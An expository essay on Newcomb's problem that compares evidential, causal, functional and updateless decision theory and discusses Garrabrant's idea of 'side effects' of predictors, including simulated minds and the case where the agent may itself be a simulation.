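# Side effects beyond the output: consequences of a decision that run through a predictor's model of the agent

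## Newcomb's problem, predictors and the ways to value a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what each of its options would lead to. In most of the field's examples, a decision affects the world only through the act itself, as when a student's decision to study affects an exam result. Choosing is harder when someone else forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast. A lender who turns down a borrower because he expects a default is responding to conduct that has not happened. Decision theorists call such a forecaster a predictor, and they disagree about whether an agent should count what the predictor did in advance among the consequences of its decision.

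### The two boxes

Most of that disagreement goes back to one puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), sets out the events in this order. The predictor first studies the agent briefly in an examination room. After the agent leaves, the predictor forecasts its choice and puts $1,000 in a clear box. The predictor also puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, but leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will take both. Nobody can change the contents after that. The agent then enters a second room, where it has ample time, pencil and paper to decide whether to take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). It knows everything about the arrangement except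 the forecast.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under Neal's conditions, the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent cares only about the money, and only about this one round. It may have thought about the puzzle before, but it is free to think again in the second room and change its mind. The predictor is right with some probability R, which is the same for agents who take one box and agents who take both. Nothing else the agent knows about itself or the predictor should give it reason to think the probability differs from R.

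The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more than taking one, whichever forecast the predictor made, as each column of the table shows. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

### Two ways to work out what a choice is worth

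Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that it should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Under both theories, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results, but the theories differ over which probability to use.

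The evidential formula, which Armendt takes from Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, is

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world (in this case, opaque box full and opaque box empty), U is the value the agent puts on an outcome, and P(S | A) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. The causal formula, in the version of the philosopher David Lewis, is

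CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

In this version, each S must be something the agent's act cannot influence, so its probability stays the same whichever act the agent considers. Robert Stalnaker proposed another version, which uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, then S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats the two as equivalent for cases like Newcomb's. The same entry illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

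For EDT, the probability that the opaque box is full is R if the agent takes one box and 1 − R if it takes both. Taking dollars as the measure of value, the sums are

One box: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

Both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. Neal notes that with a ratio of ten to one, it rises to 0.55.

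For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has come and gone, so p is the same in both sums:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Both boxes win by $1,000, and R does not appear anywhere. The agent does not even need to know p.

| Accuracy R | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes | CDT: gain from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
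| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

People's intuitions do not closely match either column. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be right. Neal disagrees about the 0.6 case and believes many people would still take one box. Some philosophers who generally accept two-boxing make an exception for a predictor who cannot err, arguing that the choice is then simply between $1 million and $1,000. Strict causal theorists make no exception, because an agent who took one box and found $1 million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

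Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good version of the case for taking both boxes. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which option would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can take both boxes without seeing the signal, or even having such a friend. Schwarz has the two-boxer answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by pointing out that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. A one-boxer will find this irrelevant, because in Newcomb's problem the agent's own choice separates the rich group from the poor one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% took both boxes, 31% took one, and the rest were undecided or favoured some other answer.

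### How a predictor could know

The sums above describe the predictor with a single number, R. But two predictors with the same R may work in quite different ways, and an agent that knows which kind it faces may have reason to choose differently.

The least exotic way to predict people's choices is to sort people by their traits. Neal describes a predictor who divides the population into categories by traits such as place of birth, height and whether a person has ever taken a philosophy course. Earlier trials, in which people wrongly believed they faced a proven predictor, have shown what share of each category takes one box. In one of his examples, four-fifths of the population belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other fifth to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice of the group, the forecasts are right for 73% of one-boxers and 89%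 of two-boxers. Newcomb's problem requires equal accuracy for both, which the predictor can achieve by forecasting one box for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 14% or so of the larger. The accuracy is then 77% for both kinds of people, far above 0.5005.

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky came close to trying this in an experiment they reported in 1992. Forty subjects answered several dozen questions about similar games and then faced a Newcomb problem with small stakes. The experimenters claimed that a computer program had predicted each subject's choice from the earlier answers. No such program existed, but 65% of the subjects took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have predicted the subjects' choices correctly about 70% of the time. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they chose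 the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate the agent, by running a copy of its decision procedure, to get from 77% accuracy to something like 99.99%. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks halfway through a calculation, which a list of traits can't capture. The predictor would have to measure the agent's brain and body in great detail, run a model of the agent inside a model of the second room, and fill the boxes according to what the model chose. Nobody knows whether this could be done precisely enough for a human, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. If the agent is a program on an ordinary digital computer, though, anyone with access to the machine can copy its state exactly.

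A predictor can also reason about the agent's program without running it. Someone who knows that a chess program always captures an undefended queen can predict its move when a queen is undefended. Similarly, a predictor who knows that an agent follows CDT can go through the causal sum above, see that taking both boxes pays more at every value of R, and leave the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe predictors who do this, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also has the predictor analyse how the agent makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and the difference doesn't matter for their purposes. The line between simulating a program and reasoning about it is blurred, since a person who traces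 every step of a program on paper has arguably run it.

The difference between these methods may matter a good deal to the agent. A forecast from traits is based on what similar people have chosen, so the agent's fresh thinking in the second room does not affect it. An agent that knows enough about the sorting can even work out the forecast itself. Suppose the predictor asked only whether the agent is a philosophy student, and the agent knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. The agent can then infer that the opaque box is empty. Its own choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so the evidential case for taking one box disappears.

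A predictor may simulate the agent's deliberation before filling the boxes. If the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation, so Neal holds that even CDT can favour taking one box. If the predictor only reasons about the agent's program, there is no simulation that the agent could be. The forecast still closely tracks the program, because a competent predictor would have forecast "one box" if the program had been one that returns that answer. Causal and functional theorists dispute whether an agent should give this link any weight when no causal path runs from its act to the forecast.

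### Decision procedures as functions

Separating the agent's act from the process behind it helps to state that dispute precisely. A *decision procedure* is the process or program by which an agent gets from what it observes to what it does. One can treat it as a mathematical function, a rule that assigns exactly one *output* to each input. The input is the information available to the agent, including the description of the problem, and the output is usually an act. The full mapping from inputs to outputs is the procedure's *input-output function*.

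Suppose an agent learns the predictor's accuracy just before it chooses, and the accuracy can only be 0.5 or 0.9. The agent can take one box or both at each accuracy, so there are four possible input-output functions. An agent that follows EDT takes both boxes at 0.5 and one box at 0.9, while an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes in either case. A third agent does no calculation and reads its choice off a card marked "0.5: both; 0.9: one". It has the same input-output function as the EDT agent, although it reaches its choices by almost entirely different steps. An *input-output account* of decision procedures ignores this difference in steps and values a procedure only by its outputs and their consequences.

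Two newer theories evaluate outputs rather than physical acts. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in the predictor's model. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories begun by Wei Dai, evaluates outputs or whole input-output functions from a standpoint before the agent's observations.

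### What counts as a side effect

The phrase "side effect" comes from programming, where a function is a piece of code that takes some values and returns another. A side effect is any change the function makes to the state of the program around it, other than by returning its value. Code that only adds two numbers and returns the sum has no side effects. If it also increases a counter that other parts of the program read, it has one, and replacing the call with the bare sum could change how the program behaves. Programmers call a function *pure* if it has no side effects and always returns the same value for the same inputs. Apart from the time it takes to run, a pure function affects the rest of the program only through the value it returns.

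The mathematician Scott Garrabrant borrowed the term "side effect" from programming for his blog post *Functional Side Effects* (2014), which applies it to decision theory and argues that more matters about a procedure than its output. A commenter objected that he was overloading the term, which programmers use for what a function changes when something calls it. That definition excludes what happens when a third party studies the source code without calling the function, as well as any moral importance the running computation may have. Garrabrant conceded that his cases fall outside the definition but defended the analogy. Later in the thread, he said he regretted the language.

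In decision theory, a side effect of running a procedure is a consequence that does not follow from the procedure's output on the input at hand. Even a pure function can have side effects in this sense. Suppose the agent in the example above faces an accuracy of 0.9, and a bystander who has studied its procedure pays $10 to any agent that would have taken both boxes at 0.5. The payment is a side effect because it does not follow from the output at 0.9, though it does follow from the input-output function as a whole. If the bystander instead pays only agents that do the sums, and not an agent that reads its answers from a card, the payment is a side effect in a stricter sense, because it does not follow even from the whole input-output function. Someone who knows every output the procedure would give can work out all of its side effects except those of this stricter kind.

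The million dollars in Newcomb's problem is hard to classify because it depends on what counts as the agent's output. If the output is a physical act, the million does not follow from it, because the predictor decided whether to fill the box beforehand. If the output is the value of a function that the predictor has also computed, the million follows from it as directly as the $1,000 does. Garrabrant leans towards the second reading, at least for simulations. He counts what a procedure returns inside a simulation of the agent as a direct result of its output, not a side effect.

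## The argument that a procedure's output is not all that matters

In *Functional Side Effects*, Garrabrant says that every function can have side effects. He thinks the familiar argument for building programs out of pure functions, that they have no side effects, is too simple. In both of his examples, the function is the predictor's program, not the agent's decision procedure. But his point is about programs in general, so if it holds for a predictor, it also holds for an agent.

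### What Omega's program does besides filling the box

In his version of Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant treats the predictor, an artificial intelligence called Omega, as a single function. Omega takes in information about the agent and the universe and returns the sum that goes into the opaque box, either 1,000,000 or 0. The agent takes only that box and finds the million. Garrabrant claims that running Omega returned 1,000,000 and also had the side effect that the agent took one box.

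His evidence is a comparison with a program that makes no predictions. If Omega had returned 1,000,000 without simulating the agent, and the agent knew this, the agent would have taken both boxes. The opaque box holds the same amount in both cases but the agent chooses differently, so the amount can't explain the choice.

Unfortunately, the two stories differ in several ways at once. Only one program runs a simulation, and it would have returned 0 for a two-boxer, while the other presumably pays everybody. The agent's beliefs also differ, because it knows which kind of program it faces. Garrabrant expects critics to point to the beliefs or to the payments to two-boxers, and he presents both replies as the reader's.

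According to the reply about beliefs, the agent took one box because it believed that Omega had simulated it, and the simulation itself had no effect on the choice. The choice follows the belief even when the belief is false. An agent that wrongly thinks Omega simulated it will still take one box, even if the program actually pays everyone. An agent that Omega did simulate will take both boxes if it is sure that the program pays everyone.

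According to the reply about payments, the agent took one box because Omega returns 1,000,000 for one-boxers and 0 for two-boxers. On this view, only that pattern matters, and any program with the same input-output function would have had the same effect on the agent. To test this, one can replace the simulation with a table that lists the right number for every possible agent, though the table would be too large for anyone to build. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a blog post about replacing a brain with a lookup table, puts a table covering conversations of only twenty remarks, with ten words to a remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, at 7.6 × 10^585 entries. But if Omega's table did exist, a one-boxer who knew about it would have the same reason to take one box as before, unless the agent had been relying on the chance that it was the simulation.

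Garrabrant calls both replies reasonable. In the comments he goes further and grants that in Newcomb's problem the agent's action probably does depend only on Omega's outputs, if those include the outputs Omega would have given in counterfactual worlds. So the example shows only that the one number Omega actually returned is not enough to explain what the agent does. It does not show that anything matters beyond the input-output function. To show that, Garrabrant needs a case in which the whole function stays the same and something important still changes.

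### Two programs that both return 0

Garrabrant asks which of two programs, Omega 1 or Omega 2, the reader would prefer to have run. Each simulates the agent for an hour and then returns 0. Omega 1 spends the hour torturing the simulation, while Omega 2 tries to give the simulation whatever it values. (Garrabrant wrote that Omega 2 tries to "simulate the values" of the simulation, apparently a slip for "satisfy".)

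This is a much cleaner comparison than the one in the Newcomb story.

| | Omega that simulates, against a program that always returns 1,000,000 | Omega 1 against Omega 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number returned this time | Same | Same |
| Numbers returned for other agents | Different | Same |
| What the agent knows about the program that ran | Different | Same, if nobody tells it |
| Running time | Probably different | Same |
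| What happens during the run | Different | Different |

Garrabrant stipulates that Omega 1 and Omega 2 differ only in how they treat the simulation, which implies, though he does not spell it out, that they would return the same number for every agent. The argument depends on their outputs being the same. If the value of running a program depended only on its input-output function, two programs with the same function would be equally good to run. But most people would much rather have Omega 2 run than Omega 1, so for them the value of a run depends on something more than the function.

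One run can be better than the other even if the agent's beliefs are also the same in both. Suppose the agent never learns which program ran. Its memories, its money and the rest of its life are the same either way, but it can still prefer that Omega 2 ran. Garrabrant argues that people can have preferences about things they never find out. Someone who leaves money to a school in her will wants the school to spend it well, although she won't be there to see it. The agent does need beliefs about what each program does in order to prefer one, but it has those beliefs whichever program runs, so they can't be what makes one run better than the other.

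Still, Garrabrant's examples are not quite parallel. In the Newcomb story, the alleged side effect is the agent's taking one box, which happens outside the program, while in the torture story it happens inside the program and the agent does nothing. A critic may say that the agent's belief explains its one-boxing. That explanation doesn't apply to the torture story, where there is no act to explain, but it could still be right about Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant seems to accept this, because he says only that the replies do not carry over to other situations, and he concludes only that the input-output model is "sometimes" an oversimplification.

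### Whether the simulation can suffer

The preference for Omega 2 makes little sense if the simulated hour is just arithmetic that nobody experiences. The idea that somebody might experience it is older than Garrabrant's post. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a machine looking for the most accurate possible model of the people around it. The model would have to predict everything people say, including what they say about their own experience. He thought the best such model might be detailed enough to be a person itself. If the machine ran a good enough model of Yudkowsky to find out how he would answer "Who are you?", the model would think of itself as Yudkowsky.

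Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work, argues more cautiously that a running model of a man, Fred, need not be Fred, or even human, for its suffering to matter. A predictor that tests thousands of hypotheses about an unhappy Fred might create thousands of unhappy minds and then end them. This harm would occur inside the computation, whatever the predictor did to the outside world. Omega 1 also causes suffering inside its computation, but does so on purpose.

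It is unclear whether a simulation can suffer. Arbital describes the dispute over which programs are conscious as unusually extreme, and suggests that possibly nobody understands the matter. One proposal is to look for a test that returns only "not a person" or "don't know", and never returns "not a person" for a program that is a person. A test that returned "not a person" only for the empty program would meet this condition but be useless. A much more useful test is hard to find, because a program with a harmless description may contain almost anything. For example, a big enough model of bodies moving under gravity could, in principle, encode a computer that encodes a person.

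Some people doubt that running the simulation makes a moral difference, even if the people in it are real. *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 blog post, gives the example of someone who asks a predictor what an engineer would do if offered a contract. The predictor might answer by simulating the engineer's mind, and so create a person who can suffer and who dies when the simulation stops. A commenter suggested that simulating somebody could be more like looking through a window than making a copy. If every possible person already exists somewhere in a multiverse, declining to run the simulation helps the sufferer no more than looking away would. On that view, there is no reason to prefer Omega 2 to Omega 1, since both simulated hours exist regardless.

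I think the window view would prove too much if all universes existed equally. A multiverse of that sort also contains every ordinary act of cruelty, and few people conclude that committing one makes no difference. But the view's proponent raises the possibility that some universes "exist more" than others. The commenter asks whether running a simulation adds to the existence of the people in it, and whether running it a thousand times adds a thousand times as much. Anyone who thinks that it adds something has a reason to prefer Omega 2 after all.

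*Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence*, a blog post, raises a related doubt by rejecting the idea that people in two runs of the same simulation are conscious twice. A reader replied that there is no strong reason to think they are conscious even once. Only the reader's doubt threatens Garrabrant's example, because the agent outside never goes through the hour of torture, so Omega 1 is not repeating an experience that somebody has already had.

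The agent can have a preference without settling any of this. Let q be its probability that the simulation can feel anything, and let D be how much worse it thinks an hour of torture is than a pleasant hour, if someone experiences it. The two programs are otherwise the same, so running Omega 2 is better by q × D. If D is 1,000 units and q is one in a hundred, the difference is 10 units. The preference disappears only if the agent is certain that the simulation feels nothing, does not care what it feels, or thinks, like the commenter with the window, that running the program changes nothing.

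Garrabrant allows for such agents with the phrase "assuming you do have a preference". His example therefore proves that an agent can have coherent preferences about things the input-output function leaves out, not that every rational agent must look beyond that function. An example without simulated minds would prove the same thing. If two programs always return 0 but one uses ten times the electricity, whoever pays the bill will prefer the other. Programmers who call a function pure know that it uses power, but they ignore the power because it is usually unimportant for their purposes, whereas an hour of torture is much harder to ignore.

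### Whether the treatment is an output after all

Several commenters thought that Garrabrant had given a new name to something ordinary. Some objected to the borrowed programming term, which one reader thought belonged to a different level of abstraction from decision theory. Other objections did not depend on the term.

One commenter held that simulating somebody is an output of Omega's program rather than a side effect, at least on some views about how to reason about one's own place in the world. The commenter also asks what would happen if Omega ran the simulation inside a rotating black hole, or somewhere else with no causal connection to the agent. It would be paradoxical for such a simulation to affect the agent's behaviour, and the commenter blames the paradox on the agent's decision theory rather than the simulation.

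The black hole is a problem for only one of Garrabrant's examples. It challenges the idea that the simulation in Newcomb's problem affects what the agent does, but not the preference between Omega 1 and Omega 2, because an agent can hope that nobody is suffering inside a black hole even if no news could ever come out.

According to another comment, the agent in Newcomb's problem changes its behaviour because it knows that Omega is simulating it. That knowledge either depends on Omega's program or it doesn't. If the agent read about the simulation in a leaflet written before the program ran, its one-boxing is not an effect of the program. If it watched the simulation on a screen, the program did affect it, but in an ordinary way that can be included in the description of what the program does. The commenter accepted that the change in behaviour can be called a side effect, but saw no benefit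 in doing so.

Garrabrant agreed that one can treat the change in behaviour as an effect of Omega's function, but denied that the function's output produces it. He therefore distinguished two senses of "side effect". In the first, a side effect is an effect that does not follow from the single output the program gave. Both of his examples contain one, because neither the agent's one-boxing nor the torture follows from the number returned. In the second, stricter sense, a side effect is an effect that the entire function does not explain. Only the torture meets this definition, since Omega's full pattern of payments explains the one-boxing.

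He then reversed his position and said that both examples were side effects, arguing that the agent's choice depends on what Omega does in counterfactual universes and not only on what it does with different inputs. It's hard to see the difference, because his Omega takes information about the universe as part of its input, so a different universe would normally mean a different input. Omega could produce different results from the same input if something else affected it, such as a hardware fault, but Garrabrant doesn't mention this possibility. His earlier answer seems better. He admitted in the same thread that he was confused by the issue, and that he wanted to get people thinking outside the input-output model more than to offer a coherent solution.

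The commenters are right that one can always count the torture as part of the output by defining a program's output as everything that happens when it runs. Omega 1 and Omega 2 then have different outputs, and the example no longer counts against judging programs by their output. But this definition also includes the steps by which a program reaches its answer, and an account that considers those steps is no longer an input-output account.

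UDT shows that a theory can avoid this problem without stretching the word. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced the theory, Wei Dai imagines an agent with source code S, which receives an input X and must choose an output Y. The agent has preferences about how various programs run, and the physical universe can be one of those programs, with S running somewhere inside it. The value of choosing Y is

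Value of Y = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of execution histories, one for each program the agent cares about. An execution history records a program's whole run, not just what it returns. P_Y(E) is the probability of those histories if S returns Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), which states the theory more formally, also lists the agent's possible outputs separately from the histories that each program might produce.

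Omega 1 and Omega 2 have different execution histories, so a UDT agent can value them differently although both return 0. One of Garrabrant's commenters made a similar point about a later version of UDT, saying that the agent considers whatever will happen throughout the world, including what Garrabrant calls side effects. But a UDT agent still chooses only among outputs. It compares the consequences of S returning Y with those of S returning something else, and does not compare two ways S might arrive at Y. So if Garrabrant has a complaint against UDT, as he thinks he does in the case of two copies with different numbers, it must be about the agent's options, not what it can value.

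### Caring about a run and controlling it

Omega 1 and Omega 2 give good support to the claim that a run can matter to an agent beyond its input-output function. They give no support to the claim that the agent's own choice controls what happens in the run. Garrabrant asks which program the agent would rather have run, but the agent cannot pick one, and Omega 1 tortures the simulation whatever the simulation decides.

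An effect like that, however terrible, makes no difference to a choice. Suppose the agent can take or leave $1,000, and counts the torture as a loss of D dollars. If Omega 1 has run, taking the money is worth 1,000 − D and leaving it is worth −D. Taking the money is therefore better by $1,000, just as it would be if Omega 2 had run.

The argument would work even if the simulation were not of the agent, although the resemblance makes the example more vivid. If Omega 1 tortured a simulated stranger instead, a decent person would still prefer Omega 2, and nobody would suggest that this person's decision procedure was responsible for what happened to the stranger.

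Getting from caring to control requires a further premise about what an agent decides when its decision procedure runs in more than one place. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* proposes that a person can exist at several points in time and control what comes after each of them, though nothing before the earliest. It adds that, to a closer approximation, the same is true of the person's decision algorithm, which exists in many more places than the whole person does. Garrabrant's example does not establish this premise.

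A small change to the example makes the premise matter. A new program puts the simulation in front of Newcomb's two boxes. It tortures the simulation for an hour if it takes both boxes, treats it well for an hour if it takes one, and returns 0 in either case. The real agent chooses after the hour is over and knows how the program works. Setting aside the chance that it is itself the simulation, it therefore knows that the opaque box is empty and that taking both boxes will get it $1,000. The treatment is still a side effect of the program in the stricter sense, because the program returns 0 for everybody. But it is not a side effect of the agent's decision procedure if, like Garrabrant, one counts what the procedure returns inside a simulation as a direct result of its output.

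Two agents who care equally about the simulation can now disagree about what to do. One reasons that the hour is over and nothing can change it, so it takes both boxes for the $1,000. The other reasons that the simulation must have made the same choice it makes, because both follow the same procedure. It concludes that the $1,000 comes with an hour of torture and takes only the empty box. Both would have preferred Omega 2 to Omega 1.

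## When causal decision theory counts effects through a simulation

The agent that took both boxes for the extra $1,000 had assumed that it was the real participant. If it was the simulation, its choice would determine whether the program later tortured it. That would be an ordinary causal effect, so even a strict causal decision theorist would advise the agent to leave the $1,000.

CDT counts every effect that lies on a causal path from the act, and no others. It has no special rule about predictors, so Newcomb's problem doesn't show that it ignores everything a predictor does with its model of the agent. What CDT recommends depends on when and how the predictor makes its prediction.

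### Deciding before the prediction

Suppose an agent hears about the boxes a week before its examination. It can sign a contract that obliges it to pay a stranger $2,000 if it takes both boxes, and the predictor will see the contract. Signing comes before the forecast and helps to cause it, so CDT counts the effect of signing on whether the million is in the box. If the predictor is equally accurate whether or not people have signed, CDT gives signing the same value that EDT gives taking one box, and gives not signing the same value that EDT gives taking both. At an accuracy of 0.9, those values are $900,000 and $101,000, so a CDT agent would pay up to $799,000 for the contract before the examination, but nothing once it is in the second room.

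Neal points out that deliberating before the predictor fills the boxes might also influence the forecast, so he insists that the agent have ample time to think afterwards. He rejects a proposal to predict choices from brain activity that appears 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, because nobody can deliberate in under half a second. Some philosophers hold that the real decision always comes before the prediction, because thinking in the second room only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal replies that people sometimes reconsider a view and reach a quite different one.

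In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett reports that the causal theorist James Joyce thinks it is rational to become a one-boxer if one expects to face Newcomb's problem, but to take both boxes once the prediction is fixed. Joyce sees no inconsistency in this, since one can change the prediction by becoming a one-boxer but not by taking one box.

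Some predictions are made too early for any commitment to help. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing the agent does later can change that prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes at every point in the agent's life.

### A predictor who only sorts people

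Neal thinks an agent should also take both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories by their traits. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. An agent that reaches for both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, though reaching for them didn't empty it. Something in the agent's background probably influenced both its choice and the earlier choices of similar people, which the predictor studied.

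Neal compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Nearly everybody agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. He thinks the same reasoning applies to the boxes but is harder to see there. It is easy to picture a lesion being present or absent, but nobody can list all the ways growing up in a town might affect someone's choice.

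Neal also uses a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the common cause is a single gene. Before choosing, the agent can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant it has, and therefore what the predictor put in the box. It will take both boxes whatever the result, so it might as well take both now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that the test changes the problem. The agent's choice is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards, so different acts may be rational at the two times. I don't think Neal has an argument that would move Ahmed, and Neal admits that many one-boxers remain unpersuaded. But they disagree about whether CDT is right, not about what it recommends, since no causal path runs from the act to the forecast and there is no simulation that the agent could be.

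### A predictor who runs a conscious simulation

The case changes if the predictor simulates the agent's deliberation in full and the simulation is conscious. The simulated participant has the same kind of thoughts as the real one, so neither can tell which it is. The real participant's choice determines which boxes it takes home. The simulated participant's choice determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Neal assumes that both want the real participant to get as much money as possible, and works out what the real participant receives in each case:

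| | Agent is real; simulation takes one box | Agent is real; simulation takes both | Agent is simulated; real participant takes one box | Agent is simulated; real participant takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

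Taking both boxes no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if the agent is real, but worse by $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated. Neither figure depends on what the other participant does, so a CDT agent needs only the probability that it is real. Neal assumes that nothing the agent knows favours either possibility, which makes the probability 1/2:

CDT gain from one box = 1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

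An EDT agent also needs the probability that the other participant makes the same choice, which is R if the simulation is good. Taking the columns of the table in order, its sums are

One box: R/2 × 1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × 0 + R/2 × 1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × 1,001,000

Both boxes: (1 − R)/2 × 1,001,000 + R/2 × 1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × 0 + R/2 × 1,000

The terms with 1,001,000 cancel, which leaves

EDT gain from one box = 1,000,000R − 1,000R = 999,000R

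Both theories recommend one box, but at an accuracy close to 1 the EDT figure is almost twice the CDT figure. If both participants take one box instead of two, the real participant gains $999,000, an average of $499,500 per decision. CDT counts only what the agent's own decision causes, while EDT also counts what it indicates about the other participant's decision. Under EDT, the agent's choice of one box raises the probability that the other participant takes one box from 1 − R to R. This adds (2R − 1) × $499,500, bringing the total to $999,000R. At R = 0.5, the agent's choice gives no evidence about the other participant's, and the two figures are equal.

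Neal's claim that CDT favours one box whatever the value of R is true if the errors arise in the simulation, as his table assumes, because the box then always matches what the simulated participant chose. But he also mentions a predictor with an excellent simulation and a careless assistant, who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the simulation is perfect and the assistant makes all the errors, a simulated participant's choice changes the chance of a full box by only 2R − 1. The CDT gain is then 1/2 × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 500, which is positive only if R is above 0.5005, the same accuracy at which EDT switches to one box in the ordinary problem.

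### Where the argument came from

Neal gave a shorter version of the argument in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He recalls in a footnote that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on the idea twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the idea on his blog in November 2005, and someone using the name Count Iblis did the same a month later. The philosopher David Lewis had come close in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and watch what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others could describe such a replica without asking whether the person choosing might be the replica.

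The 2006 version also answers the argument about a friend who can see inside the opaque box and would always signal "both". If the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there. If the friend is there and understands the situation, they will advise taking one box.

Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argued that a reliable predictor must simulate the agent, because an agent can base its choice on anything. In his example, a man at the boxes remembers a summer camp, a counsellor named Andrew and some hidden candy bars, counts 27 letters in the names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor must be able to foresee everything it might depend on. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science that are as hard as any in their class. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour, so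 by his definition any such predictor contains a copy of the agent. He repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), adding that a simulated agent affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

Commenters on the blog post doubted that predicting one choice requires simulating the whole agent. One suggested that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Another said that people have limited computing power and can't really base a decision on just any aspect of their lives. The commenter with the best objection imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous, so that the predictor could just check whether the agent had read it and agreed with it. The predictor would then need no simulation, so the agent could not be one, and CDT would again recommend taking two boxes.

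That objection seems right to me about most people most of the time. Someone who decided years ago to take one box and never wavers is easy to predict. Aaronson's argument applies to a predictor who is also right about people who choose by counting letters. An agent that knows only the predictor's record may not know which kind of predictor it faces.

### How likely the agent must think it is that it is simulated

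The agent doesn't need even odds. Let s be its probability of being the simulation. One box has the higher expected value for CDT if

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000 > 0

which gives s > 1,000/1,001,000, or 1/1001. An agent that puts the probability at exactly one in a thousand comes out ahead by a dollar. With prizes in a ratio of ten to one, the threshold would be 1/11.

| Probability of being the simulation | CDT gain from one box |
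|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 1/100 | $9,010 |
| 1/4 | $249,250 |
| 1/3 | $332,667 |
| 1/2 | $499,500 |

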